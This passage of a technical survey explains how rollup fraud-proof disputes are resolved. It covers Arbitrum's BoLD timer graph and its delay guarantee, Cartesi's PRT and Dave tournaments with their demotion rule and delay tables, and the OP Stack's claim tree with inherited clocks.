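History commitments alone would have fixed most of the delay in Arbitrum's old protocol. Once nobody can misplay the true claim, Alvarez and colleagues note, it would be fairly easy to have that claim fight a separate match against every false one, all at the same time and all over within two challenge periods. BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, keeps this time limit but does away with matches. The contract records all claims in one shared graph and chooses between them by how long each part of a claim has gone uncontested. ("Liquidity" refers to the money that users can withdraw to Ethereum once the dispute ends.)

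### Claims as roots of a shared graph

Each node in the graph is a statement about a stretch of the computation. It holds one hash that commits to the states before the stretch and another that commits to the states within it. A claim enters the graph as a root node, which covers the whole computation, so the only state before its stretch is state 0.

Two nodes are rivals if they cover the same stretch and agree on everything before it but disagree about the stretch. All roots are therefore rivals. Lower down, two nodes can disagree about the same stretch without being rivals. If a false claim goes wrong at state 1, its version of states 3 and 4 is not a rival of the true version, because the two already disagree about an earlier state.

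The basic protocol has three moves.

- **Posting a root.** The player submits a history commitment for the whole computation, with a bond.
- **Bisecting a node.** The player reveals the two hashes directly below the node's own, and the contract adds a child for each half of the stretch.
- **Proving a step.** Once a node covers a single step, a player can submit a one-step proof. If it is valid, the contract adds a special child called a proof node.

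The contract accepts a bisection or a proof only for a node that has a rival and has no children yet. If a bisection produces a child that is already in the graph, the contract links the existing node to its new parent instead of making a copy. So two claims that agree on the first half of the computation but differ on the second share one node for the first half.

### How the timers add up

To establish the true claim by bisecting it down to single steps and proving each one, the defender would need 2⁵⁵ proofs, or about 36 quadrillion. BoLD instead treats the time a node has stood without a rival as evidence for it. If nobody has posted an alternative for days, the node is probably correct, or else its correctness doesn't affect the outcome.

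Each node has its own timer, which starts when the node enters the graph and stops for good when a rival appears:

own time = (time of first rival, or now if there is none) − time of creation.

If a node already has a rival when it enters the graph, its timer stays at zero. A proof node's timer counts as infinite as soon as the node is created.

The contract combines these timers from the bottom up. For a node with children,

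total time = own time + the smaller of the two children's totals.

A node without children has a total equal to its own time, and a node with a proof node beneath it has an infinite total. A root's total also equals the smallest sum of the nodes' own times along any path from the root to the bottom of the graph.

The rule takes the smaller total because a stretch of computation is correct only if both halves are. A false claim can be right about the first half, and the node for that half may go days without a rival. That time doesn't help the claim if the total for its version of the second half stays at zero.

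The contract confirms the first root whose total reaches the confirmation threshold, which is about one challenge period. If two roots reached it at the same moment, neither would win, but the guarantee below rules this out as long as the defender plays. The defender watches every path under the true root that is still short of the threshold. If a path ends in a node with a rival, the defender bisects or proves that node. Otherwise, it waits.

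### One true claim against three false ones

In this example, a computation has four steps and the confirmation threshold is 168 hours, or one week. Each of the defender's moves takes an hour to reach the base layer. The defender posts the true claim at hour 0. The adversary will post three false claims, A, B and C. A is wrong from state 4 onward, B from state 3 and C from state 1. For now, nobody censors transactions.

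1. At hour 10, the adversary posts A. The true root's own timer stops at 10 hours. A's root had a rival from the start, so its own timer stays at zero.
2. At hour 11, the defender bisects the true root into one node for states 1–2 and another for states 3–4. Neither has a rival, so both timers start and the true claim's total continues from 10.
3. The adversary stalls for twenty hours. By hour 31, the true claim has a total of 30 hours and A still has zero. If the adversary never moved again, the true claim would reach 168 at hour 169.
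4. At hour 31, the adversary bisects A. A is right about states 1–2, so it shares the defender's node for them. Its version of states 3–4 is a rival of the true one, whose timer stops at 20 hours. The defender bisects the true node an hour later, into state 3 and state 4.
5. At hour 40, the adversary posts B and C and bisects both immediately. B's version of states 3–4 adds a second rival to a node that already had one, which changes nothing yet. C's version of states 1–2 is a rival of the true node there and stops its timer at 29 hours. The defender bisects that node at hour 41.
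6. At hour 61, the adversary bisects the contested half of each false claim. The true nodes for states 1, 3 and 4 now have rivals, and the true claim's total stops at 59 hours. At hour 62, the defender submits a one-step proof for each of the three.
7. This leaves state 2, which nobody contests once state 1 is settled. Its timer keeps running, and the true claim's total reaches 168 at hour 170.

The deciding paths at hour 170 are as follows.

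| Path from the root | Own times in hours | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| True claim: states 1–2, state 1, proof | 10 + 29 + 20 + ∞ | ∞ |
| True claim: states 1–2, state 2 | 10 + 29 + 129 | 168 |
| True claim: states 3–4, state 3, proof | 10 + 20 + 29 + ∞ | ∞ |
| True claim: states 3–4, state 4, proof | 10 + 20 + 29 + ∞ | ∞ |
| Claim A: its states 3–4, its state 4 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Claim B: its states 3–4, its state 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
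| Claim C: its states 1–2, its state 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The longest finite timer in the graph belongs to a false node. C's version of states 3–4 has had no rival for 130 hours because it builds on a false state 2 that no other claim shares. The defender can ignore this node because C's total depends on the smaller of its two halves' timers.

The three false claims delayed confirmation by two hours. In Arbitrum's old protocol, a false claimant gained time by letting its clock run down. In BoLD, the timers of uncontested nodes under the true claim gain an hour for every hour the adversary waits, so the adversary has to keep making moves to stop them. Each move stops some timers only until the defender responds.

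### What censorship changes

Now suppose the adversary can censor for up to 160 hours and posts only claim A. It posts A at hour 10, bisects it at once and starts censoring. The defender's own bisection, which would normally have arrived at hour 11, arrives at hour 171. Until then, the graph contains A's version of states 3–4 but not the true version, so the false node has no rival for 161 hours. A's total reaches 161, seven hours short of the threshold.

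When the true node appears, the adversary immediately bisects its own node and gains another hour before the defender's next bisection arrives at hour 172. A's total then stops permanently at 162 hours, because its false state 4 now has a rival and the adversary can't prove that state. At hour 173, the defender proves the true state 4. The true claim must still wait for the path through state 3, whose node has been in the graph only since hour 171. That path reaches 168 hours at hour 329, seven hours short of two weeks.

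If the threshold had been 160 hours, no longer than the censorship budget, A would have won.

### The guarantee and why it holds

For a computation of 2ᵏ steps, the longest sequence of moves the defender can need is k + 2: posting the claim, k bisections and a proof. Let d be the longest a move can take to reach the base layer when nobody censors. Alvarez and colleagues prove that if

threshold > censorship budget + d(k + 2),

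then the contract confirms the true claim no later than

threshold + censorship budget + d(k + 2).

In the example, k is 2 and d is one hour. The threshold must be more than 164 hours, and the dispute ends by hour 332. Neither formula depends on the number of false claims. With a threshold of about one challenge period, a dispute takes about one period without censorship and at most about two with it.

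The proof first shows that the true claim accumulates enough time. Any path under the true root that is still short of the threshold gains time while its last node has no rival. If the last node has a rival, the defender has already submitted the next move, and the path is paused only because that move is in transit or the adversary is censoring it. Moves along one path can take at most d(k + 2) in total, and censorship can last no longer than the adversary's budget allows. All remaining time counts towards the path. The defender works on all paths at once, so the delays on different paths overlap instead of adding up, and an hour of censorship uses up an hour of the adversary's budget however many moves it holds back.

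It remains to show that a false claim accumulates too little time. One path runs down through the graph from the false root, following the earliest disagreement at each step. Every false node on this path has a true rival, and the true nodes form a path of their own. At most one timer on the two paths can be running at any moment. A node whose timer is running has no rival yet, and the contract accepts bisections only of nodes with rivals, so neither path can have continued below that level. The timers on the two paths therefore cannot add up to more than the time that has passed.

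By the deadline, the true path's total has reached the threshold. The false path's total is therefore at most the censorship budget plus d(k + 2), which is less than the threshold. It also can't become infinite, because the false path ends at a step the adversary cannot prove.

The argument relies on collision-resistant hash functions and a sound one-step proof, as any such game does. It also assumes that the defender posts the true claim at the outset. If a false claim appears first and the defender takes two days to answer, the false root goes unrivaled for two days, which reduces the safety margin just as two days of censorship would.

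Under these conditions, the twenty-week attack on Arbitrum's old protocol no longer works, because there are no matches for confederates to lose deliberately and anyone can answer any node at any time. An adversary can add at most about one extra challenge period of delay, and only by censoring Ethereum for nearly that long.

### Calculating totals only when needed

Recalculating every total in every block would use far too much gas, so the contract records when each node and link appeared and leaves the totals at zero until someone asks for them. Once all the paths under the true root have enough time, the defender submits update moves from the lowest nodes up to the root. Each update recalculates one node from its own timer and the last recorded totals of its children.

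The recorded totals can lag behind the real ones but never exceed them, so an outdated record cannot make a false claim win. Updates take time because each level of the graph has to wait for the level below, which adds at most k + 1 rounds of moves to both formulas. In the four-step example, the threshold must then exceed 167 hours instead of 164, and the latest possible finish moves from hour 332 to hour 335.

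### Keeping the bound with three levels

In the version Arbitrum uses, players first commit only to widely spaced states, then fill in the gaps at finer levels when a dispute reaches them. If every level were a new game with fresh clocks, three levels could take about six weeks instead of two. BoLD avoids this by treating all levels as one graph.

Once the players have narrowed their disagreement to one coarse step, a player can make a new kind of move, called a refinement, which attaches a finer commitment beneath that step's node. The player must include a Merkle proof that the finer commitment ends in the state the coarse node claims. A coarse node can have any number of these children, whether correct or incorrect.

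At these nodes, the contract adds the larger of the children's totals instead of the smaller. Suppose the nodes' own times on a path down to a true coarse step add up to 60 hours. The defender attaches the true finer commitment, which accumulates 108 hours, and an accomplice of the attacker attaches a false one that stays at zero. Adding the larger total brings the path to 168 hours and the defender wins, whereas adding the smaller would leave it at 60.

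An adversary cannot exploit this rule by attaching hundreds of finer commitments beneath a false coarse step. All of them have to end in the false state, so each is a rival of the defender's true commitment. The argument about rival paths therefore shows that each one's total is insufficient, which means the largest total is too. Alvarez and colleagues extend the proof to any number of levels by applying this reasoning one level at a time.

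Each path keeps its accumulated time when it crosses from one level to the next, and the adversary doesn't get a new censorship budget, so extra levels add only the time taken by the refinement moves. For a computation of 2ᵏ steps with L levels, the longest sequence is k + L + 1 moves. A computation of 2⁵⁵ steps therefore takes at most 59 moves with three levels, compared with 57 with one. This bound applies to choosing the winning top-level claim, and returning the bonds posted at lower levels can take longer.

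### What the defender pays for a fixed deadline

BoLD limits the length of a dispute but not the amount of work in it. The defender has to answer all the false claims within the same two weeks, and an adversary with more money can post more of them.

The number of transactions depends on how far the adversary pursues its claims. If it posts a thousand false roots and never bisects them, the defender needs only one bisection, because once the true root has children, the false roots alone can't stop the children's timers. To force more work, the adversary has to bisect its claims too. Alvarez and colleagues show that each contested true node can be assigned to one false claim so that all the nodes assigned to the same claim lie on a single path. In the single-level game, each false claim can therefore force at most k bisections and one proof.

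In the four-step example, this allows up to nine moves against three false claims. The defender needed only six (three bisections and three proofs) because some bisections countered more than one claim. Sharing helps less in a long computation. With 2⁵⁵ steps and 100 false claims whose first errors are far apart, the paths overlap only near the top, and the defender needs about 4,900 bisections and 100 proofs. The updates are additional and can outnumber the bisections. The adversary must make about 5,500 bisections of its own to force this work, and it loses its bonds.

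The defender's computation grows as well. In a two-level game with 2³⁰ coarse steps of 2²⁵ instructions each, N false claims can lead the dispute into N different coarse steps. The defender then has to calculate up to

2³⁰ + N × 2²⁵

state hashes. With 32 false claims, the fine commitments take as much hashing as the coarse one, and with 100 they take about three times as much. The defender can't do this extra work in advance, because it doesn't know which coarse steps the adversary will choose.

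The proof that the deadline doesn't depend on the number of false claims assumes that a block can hold any number of moves and that the defender already has every state hash it needs. It therefore counts only the time a move takes to reach the base layer. If the defender has too few machines, or the base layer has too little room for its transactions, the time per move grows with the number of false claims. Once this growth uses up the safety margin in the threshold, the proof no longer applies. BoLD therefore removes the old protocol's open-ended wait, but the defender must be able to finance a burst of work and finish it in time.

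For this case, Arbitrum advises the operators of other chains built with its software to monitor for challenges, reserve money for more powerful machines and counter-challenges, and rehearse their response to an attack.

### Deployment on Arbitrum

BoLD went live on Arbitrum's test network, Sepolia, on 11 December 2024, and on Arbitrum One and Nova on 12 February 2025. As of autumn 2026, Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* still lists it as the active protocol. Anyone can now post and challenge claims on Arbitrum One.

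The challenge period is 6.4 days, and the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of token holders that governs both chains, can change it. A dispute can take up to two challenge periods. The protocol also adds a small allowance for computation and a two-day grace period in which the Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over Arbitrum's contracts, can intervene. The maximum total is just under fifteen days.

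Arbitrum also rounds these figures to seven days for disputing a claim and up to seven more if the dispute starts at the last second. Under the timer rule, a true claim keeps the time it has accumulated when a rival appears, so without censorship, one that has stood for almost the whole period needs only a few more hours. The dispute lasts another week only if the adversary can keep the defender's moves off Ethereum.

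The usual censorship budget for Ethereum is about a week, but by the condition in the proof, a threshold of 6.4 days covers slightly less than 6.4 days of censorship. In the extreme case where an adversary censored for the full seven days, the guarantee would not apply, and the outcome might depend on the Security Council using its two extra days.

Arbitrum is much more cautious about BoLD on other chains. It strongly recommends that they adopt the protocol but keep a list of approved validators, because opening disputes to everyone exposes a chain to spam and to attackers with more resources than its defenders. It does not endorse open participation with settings other than those on Arbitrum One. BoLD still helps a chain that keeps its list, because the two-period limit then applies to colluding validators, as long as an honest validator on the list has the resources to answer them.

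## Tournaments: Cartesi's PRT and Dave

BoLD settles a dispute within two challenge periods because the defender answers every false claim at the same time. A tournament gives the defender less to do at any one time, but takes longer. Cartesi's researchers have designed two tournaments, Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT) in 2022 and Dave in 2024. Dave is meant to remove most of PRT's delay while keeping its low demands on the defender.

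### A bracket of claims

PRT prevents deliberate losses by matching commitments, rather than players, against each other. Each commitment covers every intermediate state, and everyone who posts the same commitment belongs to one team. After the usual bisection, the contract eliminates one of the two commitments in a match. A team that doesn't answer in time also loses.

Suppose 1,023 false claims face the true one. In the first round, the defender plays one match, while the other 1,022 claims, all Sybils, play each other. Each round eliminates half the claims, so the true claim wins after ten rounds. If the adversary doubles the number of false claims to about 2,000, the defender plays one more match.

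The defender runs and hashes the computation once, however many opponents there are. In each match, it may have to rerun the computation up to the disputed step, reveal hashes along one path through the tree and assemble a one-step proof. For p claims, Nehab and Teixeira put the effort of all its matches at

log p × (t + k × log t + k × log s),

where t is the number of steps, s the amount of memory and k the cost of hashing. This grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims.

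They tested this on the electricity-billing program they had used to measure the overhead of hashing. Their 300 dishonest players either altered a household's meter data before or just after the program checked its signature, or changed the stored result. One honest player beat them all in nine rounds. The tournament took 128 minutes on one shared machine, and the researchers estimate it would take 36 minutes if every player had eight processor cores.

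The referee in this experiment was an ordinary server, and nobody was blocking messages to it. On Ethereum, the same nine rounds could take more than two months.

### Why a round can take a week

Censorship accounts for nearly all of the difference. If nobody could censor, the contract could eliminate any claim that missed a short deadline. A tournament against a million Sybils would then take about 40 hours, assuming the two hours per match that Nehab and colleagues allow.

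If no one makes moves for a claim, the adversary may be blocking its defender's moves, so the contract has to wait a full challenge period before eliminating it. Sybils paired with each other can use up that time by making no moves. The defender may finish its own match within hours, but then has to wait for the other matches in the round before it gets its next opponent.

The PRT paper has no model of censorship and doesn't specify a clock. To compare PRT with BoLD, Alvarez and colleagues assume the chess clocks of Arbitrum's old protocol. If every match started with fresh clocks, two Sybils could run down both, and each round would take two challenge periods. The researchers therefore also consider a version where each claim has one clock for the whole tournament. When two Sybils meet, one uses up its week and loses, while the other saves its time for later. Each round then takes about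 one challenge period, and N false claims cause a delay of

⌈log₂(1 + N)⌉ challenge periods

without censorship, where the brackets mean rounding up. Censorship can add one more period.

With eight false claims, the bracket shrinks from nine claims to five, three, two and finally one. This takes four weeks without censorship and five with it, compared with one and two weeks for BoLD. Ten false claims in this tournament would also cause four weeks of delay, or five with censorship, whereas ten bonds were enough for twenty weeks in Arbitrum's old protocol.

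These figures come from the developers of a competing protocol, who had to supply the timing rules themselves. But Cartesi's researchers, Nehab and colleagues, accept the basic criticism. They describe PRT's liveness (its ability to reach a result in reasonable time) as poor, and estimate that an adversary willing to lose 3 million ether could delay even a single-level version for 22 weeks.

### Tournaments inside tournaments

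The 22-week estimate is for a single-level version. PRT as originally designed uses sparse commitments, so it needs several levels. Each match at the top level contains a tournament between finer commitments, and the next top-level round can't start until that tournament ends.

If the adversary posts N false commitments each time, the delays multiply. With L levels, Alvarez and colleagues calculate a delay of at least

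⌈log₂(1 + N)⌉ᴸ challenge periods

without any censorship. With two levels and eight false claims in each tournament, there are four rounds at the top and each lasts four weeks, which makes 16 weeks. The adversary needs fewer than 80 bonds for this. It posts eight claims at the top, and those claims fall in eight matches, each containing an inner tournament with nine entrants. That makes 80, including the defender's own entries.

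With three levels and four false claims in each tournament, the delay is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weeks, again for an estimated total of fewer than 80 bonds. Eight false claims per tournament would raise the delay to 64 weeks. BoLD's limit would still be one to two weeks.

Nehab and Teixeira's prototype had four levels but didn't show this problem. Their time estimates multiply nine rounds by the length of a match, so the inner tournaments were evidently not crowded. An adversary seeking delay would have filled them with extra commitments.

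### Larger matches

Alvarez and colleagues also describe a compromise between PRT and BoLD, in which each match of the tournament is a small BoLD game between m claims. The compromise is the same as PRT when m = 2 and the same as BoLD when all the claims are in one match. Suppose there are 999 false claims and ten claims per match. The defender faces nine false claims in each of three rounds, or 27 in total, compared with ten in a tournament of pairs and 999 in BoLD. Even with censorship, the tournament would end after about four weeks, compared with eleven for a tournament of pairs and two for BoLD.

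In this scheme, each round opens at a fixed time, even if a few matches from the previous round are still running. A defender delayed by censorship can then start its next match late. The researchers argue that this is safe because an adversary who censors early gains nothing over one who saves its whole censorship budget for the last round. The budget therefore adds to the length of the tournament only once. But Sybils can still use up their own clocks, so every round takes at least a challenge period.

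### Dave's short rounds

Dave shortens the rounds by making a missed deadline much less serious. A claim that runs out of time is demoted but stays in the dispute, and the contract eliminates it only after many demotions. The designers recommend groups of four claims, a grace period of eight hours and elimination at 21 demotions.

1. Players have one challenge period to post rival claims, and the rounds start as soon as there are two different claims.
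2. The contract divides the claims into groups of at most G. Within a group, every claim plays every other at the same time, so with G = 4 the defender has at most three matches.
3. Each side of a match has a chess clock with nine hours on it, one for making its moves and eight as a grace period. All matches in a round start and end together, after 18 hours.
4. A claim that wins all its matches wins its group and keeps its record. Every other claim in the group receives one demotion. A claim that is alone in the last group counts as having won.
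5. The contract eliminates any claim that reaches K demotions. It then regroups the rest and starts another round, until a single claim remains and at least one challenge period has passed.

Even when a claim loses to a valid proof, the contract only demotes it, although eliminating it at once would be safe. The designers left out immediate elimination for simplicity, because it wouldn't shorten the worst case. A Sybil can always choose to lose by staying silent instead.

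Dave's coarse steps spare it PRT's extra levels. PRT could use them too, but its rounds would still take a week each.

### Why censorship can't eliminate the defender

The value of K comes from

K = censorship budget / grace period.

With a budget of 168 hours and a grace period of eight, K is 21.

An uncensored defender needs at most one hour of its clock in each match. To make it run out of time, the adversary has to censor it for the other eight hours. One spell of censorship can make the defender lose all three matches in its group, but it is demoted only once. If the adversary does this in 20 rounds, it has used 160 hours of its budget and the defender is still in the dispute. The contract can eliminate a Sybil that stays silent in 21 rounds, because censorship doesn't explain its silence.

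A 21st demotion of the defender would use exactly the last eight hours of the budget, so implementations need to handle this boundary carefully. The paper is inconsistent about it. In the main description, a claim is eliminated at K demotions, but a later passage treats only claims with more than K demotions as certainly dishonest.

In Dave, a claim's defenders can stay silent for about a week in total, as they could with an ordinary chess clock. This allowance is spread over the whole dispute, so the contract doesn't have to wait a week before starting each new round.

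### Why the adversary must not choose the pairings

Before each round, the contract sorts the claims by number of demotions and groups them in that order, so claims mostly face others with a similar number.

Nehab and colleagues explain the reason with groups of two. If the adversary could decide who plays whom, it would split its Sybils into two halves and pair each Sybil in the first half with one in the second. The first half would lose every match and leave after K rounds, while the second half would still have no demotions. The adversary could then repeat this with the survivors.

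With K = 21 and rounds of 18 hours, each halving would take almost 16 days. Eliminating a million Sybils would take more than ten months, so short rounds alone would not have improved on PRT.

Sorting prevents this because a Sybil without demotions has to face other claims without demotions, and all but one claim in each group are demoted. The adversary has a choice only in groups that mix claims with different records, which form when the number of claims with the same record doesn't divide evenly into groups.

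A small example shows how much this choice matters. In it, one true claim faces three Sybils, A, B and C, in groups of two. A claim leaves the tournament after three demotions, and nobody censors the defender.

| After round | Defender | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | out |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| 5 | 0 | out | 2 | |
| 6 | 0 | | out | |

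The adversary's only real choice is in round 3, when B meets C. It lets B win, which eliminates C but keeps B at one demotion. If it had saved C, then A, B and C would all have had two demotions. Two of them would have left in round 4 and the last in round 5, one round earlier than when B wins.

### A limit on the number of rounds

The number of rounds is at most of the order of

K + log_G N + √(K × log_G N)

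for N claims in groups of G. The logarithm reflects how quickly clean records disappear, since in each round only one claim per group can keep one. K appears because the last Sybils still need to collect enough demotions to leave.

To prove this, Nehab and colleagues track how many claims have k demotions after j rounds. In a group whose members all have k demotions, one claim stays at k and the others move to k + 1. Apart from the mixed groups, it is as if each claim tossed a weighted coin every round and received a demotion with probability 1 − 1/G. The number of claims with k demotions after j rounds is then

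N × C(j, k) × (1 − 1/G)ᵏ × (1/G)ʲ⁻ᵏ,

where C(j, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of j. After at most about 4K + log_G N + 2√(K × log_G N) rounds, this number is below one for every k smaller than K.

Only the effect of the mixed groups remains, and the proof limits it to 4k + 1 claims with k demotions. For K = 21, this adds up to at most 861 claims, whether the adversary started with a million Sybils or a billion.

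The rest of the proof deals with these survivors one demotion count at a time. Suppose at most one claim, the leader, has fewer than k demotions. If the adversary protects the leader, the claims with k demotions keep losing and soon all have more. If it lets the leader fall to k, the leader joins that group, which then shrinks to a single claim. Either way, after a limited number of rounds at most one claim has k demotions or fewer, and the argument moves on to k + 1. This takes at most 9K more rounds, which gives a total of

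13K + log_G N + 2√(K × log_G N).

For a million claims and the recommended settings, the proof's upper bound is about 312 rounds, or almost eight months. The proof shows that Dave's delay grows slowly, but the bound is far too loose to show that a dispute ends within weeks.

### Searching for the worst attack

For a more realistic figure, the researchers wrote a program that tries every choice open to the adversary. A round can have up to K − 1 mixed groups, so one position can lead to up to 2ᴷ⁻¹ others, and a complete search is possible only for small K. They ran the program for up to 4,096 claims, with K from 9 to 12 and groups of 2, 3, 5 and 9.

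One simple strategy was at least as good as any other in every case. In each mixed group, the adversary saves the claim with the fewest demotions, unless that would end the dispute and another choice wouldn't. The adversary in the small example also followed this strategy.

The researchers then calculated how long this strategy lasts for much larger numbers, including K = 21 and groups of four. The delays they report in days therefore assume that the strategy remains the best one outside the range they searched. They call the evidence compelling but acknowledge a proof would be better. For a million claims, the strategy lasts 47 rounds, less than a sixth of the proven upper bound.

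### How long a dispute lasts

The following delays are for groups of four and an eight-hour grace period, without censorship. The last column is for a faster variant proposed as future work.

| Claims, including the true one | Rounds | Basic Dave, 18-hour rounds | Faster variant, 10-hour rounds (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 15.75 days | 8.75 days |
| 2⁴ (16) | 29 | 21.75 days | 12.08 days |
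| 2⁸ (256) | 36 | 27 days | 15 days |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 47 | 35.25 days | 19.58 days |
| 2³² (about 4 billion) | 57 | 42.75 days | 23.75 days |

An adversary that uses its entire censorship budget can add 20 rounds, which take 15 days in the basic version of Dave and a little over eight in the faster one. With a million claims and full censorship, the basic version takes about 50 days. The paper's summary figure of two to five challenge periods therefore applies only when nobody censors.

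The grace period makes little difference. For a million claims, the best length of 4.7 hours would save less than two days. Group size matters more. With the best grace period for each size, a million claims take about 56 days in groups of two and 26 days in groups of eight, but in a group of eight the defender has to fight up to seven matches at once.

The faster variant removes some waiting built into the basic rounds. An 18-hour round is long enough for both sides of a match to use up their eight-hour grace periods. If the defender answers promptly and its opponent stays silent, only the opponent uses up its grace period. The variant ends each round after ten hours, even if some matches are unfinished. It measures how long each claim kept its opponents waiting, subtracts the hour allowed for moves, and adds the rest to a running total. The contract groups claims by these totals and eliminates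 any claim whose total exceeds the censorship budget.

Two Sybils can still leave their match unfinished, but the time they waste counts against them. Nehab and colleagues conjecture that the worst attack is the same as before, in which case the number of rounds stays the same and only their length changes. They haven't proved a limit for the variant, and even searching for the worst strategy would be harder because the totals are no longer whole numbers.

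### The delay from a single false claim

Dave is faster than PRT only when the attack is large enough. Against one false claim, a single-level PRT tournament takes one round, or about a week without censorship, while basic Dave takes more than two weeks because the Sybil has to collect 21 demotions. Against a million claims, PRT takes 20 weeks and Dave takes five. The researchers suggest running both protocols in parallel and using whichever finishes first.

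Shoup, who worked on BoLD, objects to Dave mainly because of such small attacks. In the faster variant, which he uses, 21 rounds of ten hours take 8.75 days. An uncontested claim waits seven days anyway, so one false claim adds 1.75 days without any censorship. With eight false claims, he calculates a total of 12 days. Single-level BoLD has no comparable delay without censorship. If the adversary can censor for seven days, one false claim adds about ten days in Dave's faster variant and about seven in BoLD.

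The basic version does much worse by the same calculation, with one false claim adding 8.75 days. Shoup's figure also depends on the false claim arriving early, so that most of the rounds take place during the normal week. In the paper's description, the rounds start only when a second claim appears, and every claim starts without demotions. An adversary might therefore cause a longer delay by waiting until the last day, unless the contract counted the lateness against it.

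In the Dave paper, written in 2024, the year before Shoup's article, Nehab and colleagues at Cartesi say they prefer a modest loss of speed to a protocol in which a well-funded or well-equipped adversary can win. The defender's work grows so slowly in Dave that an honest person with modest means is much less likely to run out of money than in BoLD, and a delayed true result does less damage than a false one.

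They also expect no large attacks, since the adversary never wins and each further Sybil adds less delay. The abstract of a 2024 conference talk on *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* makes the stronger claim that no realistic Sybil attack can cause significant delays. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the first false claim keeps basic Dave running for 15.75 days and the next million add fewer than 20 days. An attacker who only wants to annoy users would post a single false claim, and the logarithmic growth in delay doesn't protect against that. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the delay harms users and how large a bond the attacker loses.

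### What Cartesi has deployed

Cartesi runs PRT on Ethereum, in a small application called the Honeypot. Anyone who breaks the application can take the money in it. Cartesi (2025) announced the first version protected by PRT in June 2025. L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, gave it a "Stage 2" rating, its highest for decentralisation.

According to L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot*, the first Honeypot, which ran this version, is permanently frozen because the team found a bug in the PRT contracts. The application held about $600. Cartesi then released PRT 2.0, which fixed a bug that could halt the system and added bonds to discourage Sybils. A second Honeypot went live on 8 November 2025, and L2BEAT's *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2* still described it in July 2026 as protected solely by PRT.

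Cartesi uses the name "Dave" both for the algorithm with groups and demotions and for its dispute software as a whole. A post on Cartesi's governance forum by Nehab and colleagues describes Dave as a system based on PRT. Cartesi (2026) announced a test release of "Dave" in February 2026, with changes that included faster tracking of disputes and a single framework for the different types of tournament, but this doesn't mean that the algorithm was running. When Cartesi introduced the PRT Honeypot, it said that Dave would follow later, and at the end of 2025 it described the algorithm as moving beyond research. As of autumn 2026, Cartesi does not appear to have deployed the algorithm on Ethereum.

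The Honeypot tests PRT's code more than its resistance to delay. Its second version held about $1,650 in April 2026. A bug that let somebody take this money would be worth finding, but an attacker would have little reason to pay for dozens of bonds to delay withdrawals from an application whose users are warned not to deposit money they want back.

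## The OP Stack's claim tree, inherited clocks and rising bonds

BoLD and Cartesi's tournaments stop players from losing on purpose by requiring each claim to commit to every intermediate state of a computation. In the dispute game of the OP Stack, the shared software behind Optimism's OP Mainnet and many other rollups, a claim commits to only one state. Anyone can post a better answer beside a bad one, so a deliberate mistake need not harm the rest of the honest side. But this design makes it harder to decide how much time each side has left and who should receive a loser's bond.

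### A tree of claims and counterclaims

A game starts with a root claim about the rollup's state after a particular block. Under Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* specification, anyone can counter the root claim, anyone else can counter that counterclaim, and so on, forming a tree. A claim can have any number of counterclaims.

A player can counter a claim with an attack or a defence. In an attack, the player rejects the claim's state and posts a hash for an earlier state. In a defence, the player accepts the claim's state but places the disagreement later, and posts a hash for a later state. The name "defence" is confusing because the move counters the claim it answers and defends a claim further up the tree.

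In a computation of eight steps, the root gives a hash for state 8. Players can attack the root but not defend it, and they attack it by posting a hash for state 4. Someone who thinks that hash is false attacks it with a hash for state 2. Someone who thinks it is true but still supports the root defends it with a hash for state 6. The next level covers the odd-numbered states, and below that the contract can execute a single step to test a claim. The contract puts the root at position 1. An attack on the claim at position n goes to position 2n and a defence goes to 2(n + 1), so the claims about states 4, 2 and 6 are at positions 2, 4 and 6.

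The real tree is much deeper, with a standard depth of 73 according to Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*. Down to depth 30, claims are "output roots", hashes that summarise the rollup's whole state after a block. These levels can single out one block among 2³⁰, or about a billion. The levels below cover the machine's execution of that block, where 42 more halvings can single out one instruction among about 4.4 trillion. The players therefore need instruction-by-instruction records only for the blocks they dispute.

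When time runs out, the contract settles the tree from the bottom up, ending with the root. A claim falls if at least one counter to it stands. Otherwise it stands, including when nobody has countered it.

### What a single state leaves open

A hash for state 8 contains nothing about state 4, so a player who has posted the true final state can still follow it with a false midpoint. The false midpoint costs its author a bond, but another player can post the true one, and one good counter defeats the opposing claim.

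The adversary has the same freedom, so it can accept state 4 in one branch and reject it in another without settling on one version of the computation. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* describes an exhaustion attack in which a script keeps countering the correct claim at points chosen to make the defender compute a new state each time. In the worst case, the defender would have to post the entire computation on the base layer, one state at a time. The adversary can also open new games with false roots, and the defender has to respond in all the games at once.

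The same article, by a Cartesi developer, argues that no choice of settings would give the defender a relevant advantage over the adversary, and that a winning adversary can expect to recover its own bonds and take the defender's. This criticism is theoretical and leaves aside the emergency powers available on live chains.

### Inherited clocks

Anyone can join an Optimism game at any time without declaring a side, so the contract cannot give each player a clock. It relies on the tree instead. Claims at odd depths oppose the root and claims at even depths support it, and each side has 3.5 days along any line of play. (Optimism calls the root's supporters "defenders" even when the root is false, so the honest side may be either team.)

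A new claim inherits the time recorded on its grandparent, the claim two levels above it:

time used = time recorded on the grandparent + time since the parent appeared.

A direct counter to the root claim has no grandparent, so it inherits no clock time. Once the total clock time for a move reaches 3.5 days, nobody can make that move.

A 3.5-day clock covers only about half the usual censorship budget for Ethereum. After the game ends, its result takes another 3.5 days to become final, and during that time the Guardian, an emergency role, can still reject it. If nobody contests the root, the two periods add up to the usual week.

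A late move can trigger a clock extension. If the time recorded on a new claim would leave less than three hours, the contract reduces the recorded time so that exactly three hours remain. This benefits whoever next has to move on that clock. The minimum rises to six hours when the dispute is about to move from blocks to machine instructions, because players need time to generate the record of the machine's execution. It is 27 hours before a machine step, because the step may need data too large for a single transaction, and anyone can challenge that data for 24 hours after its upload.

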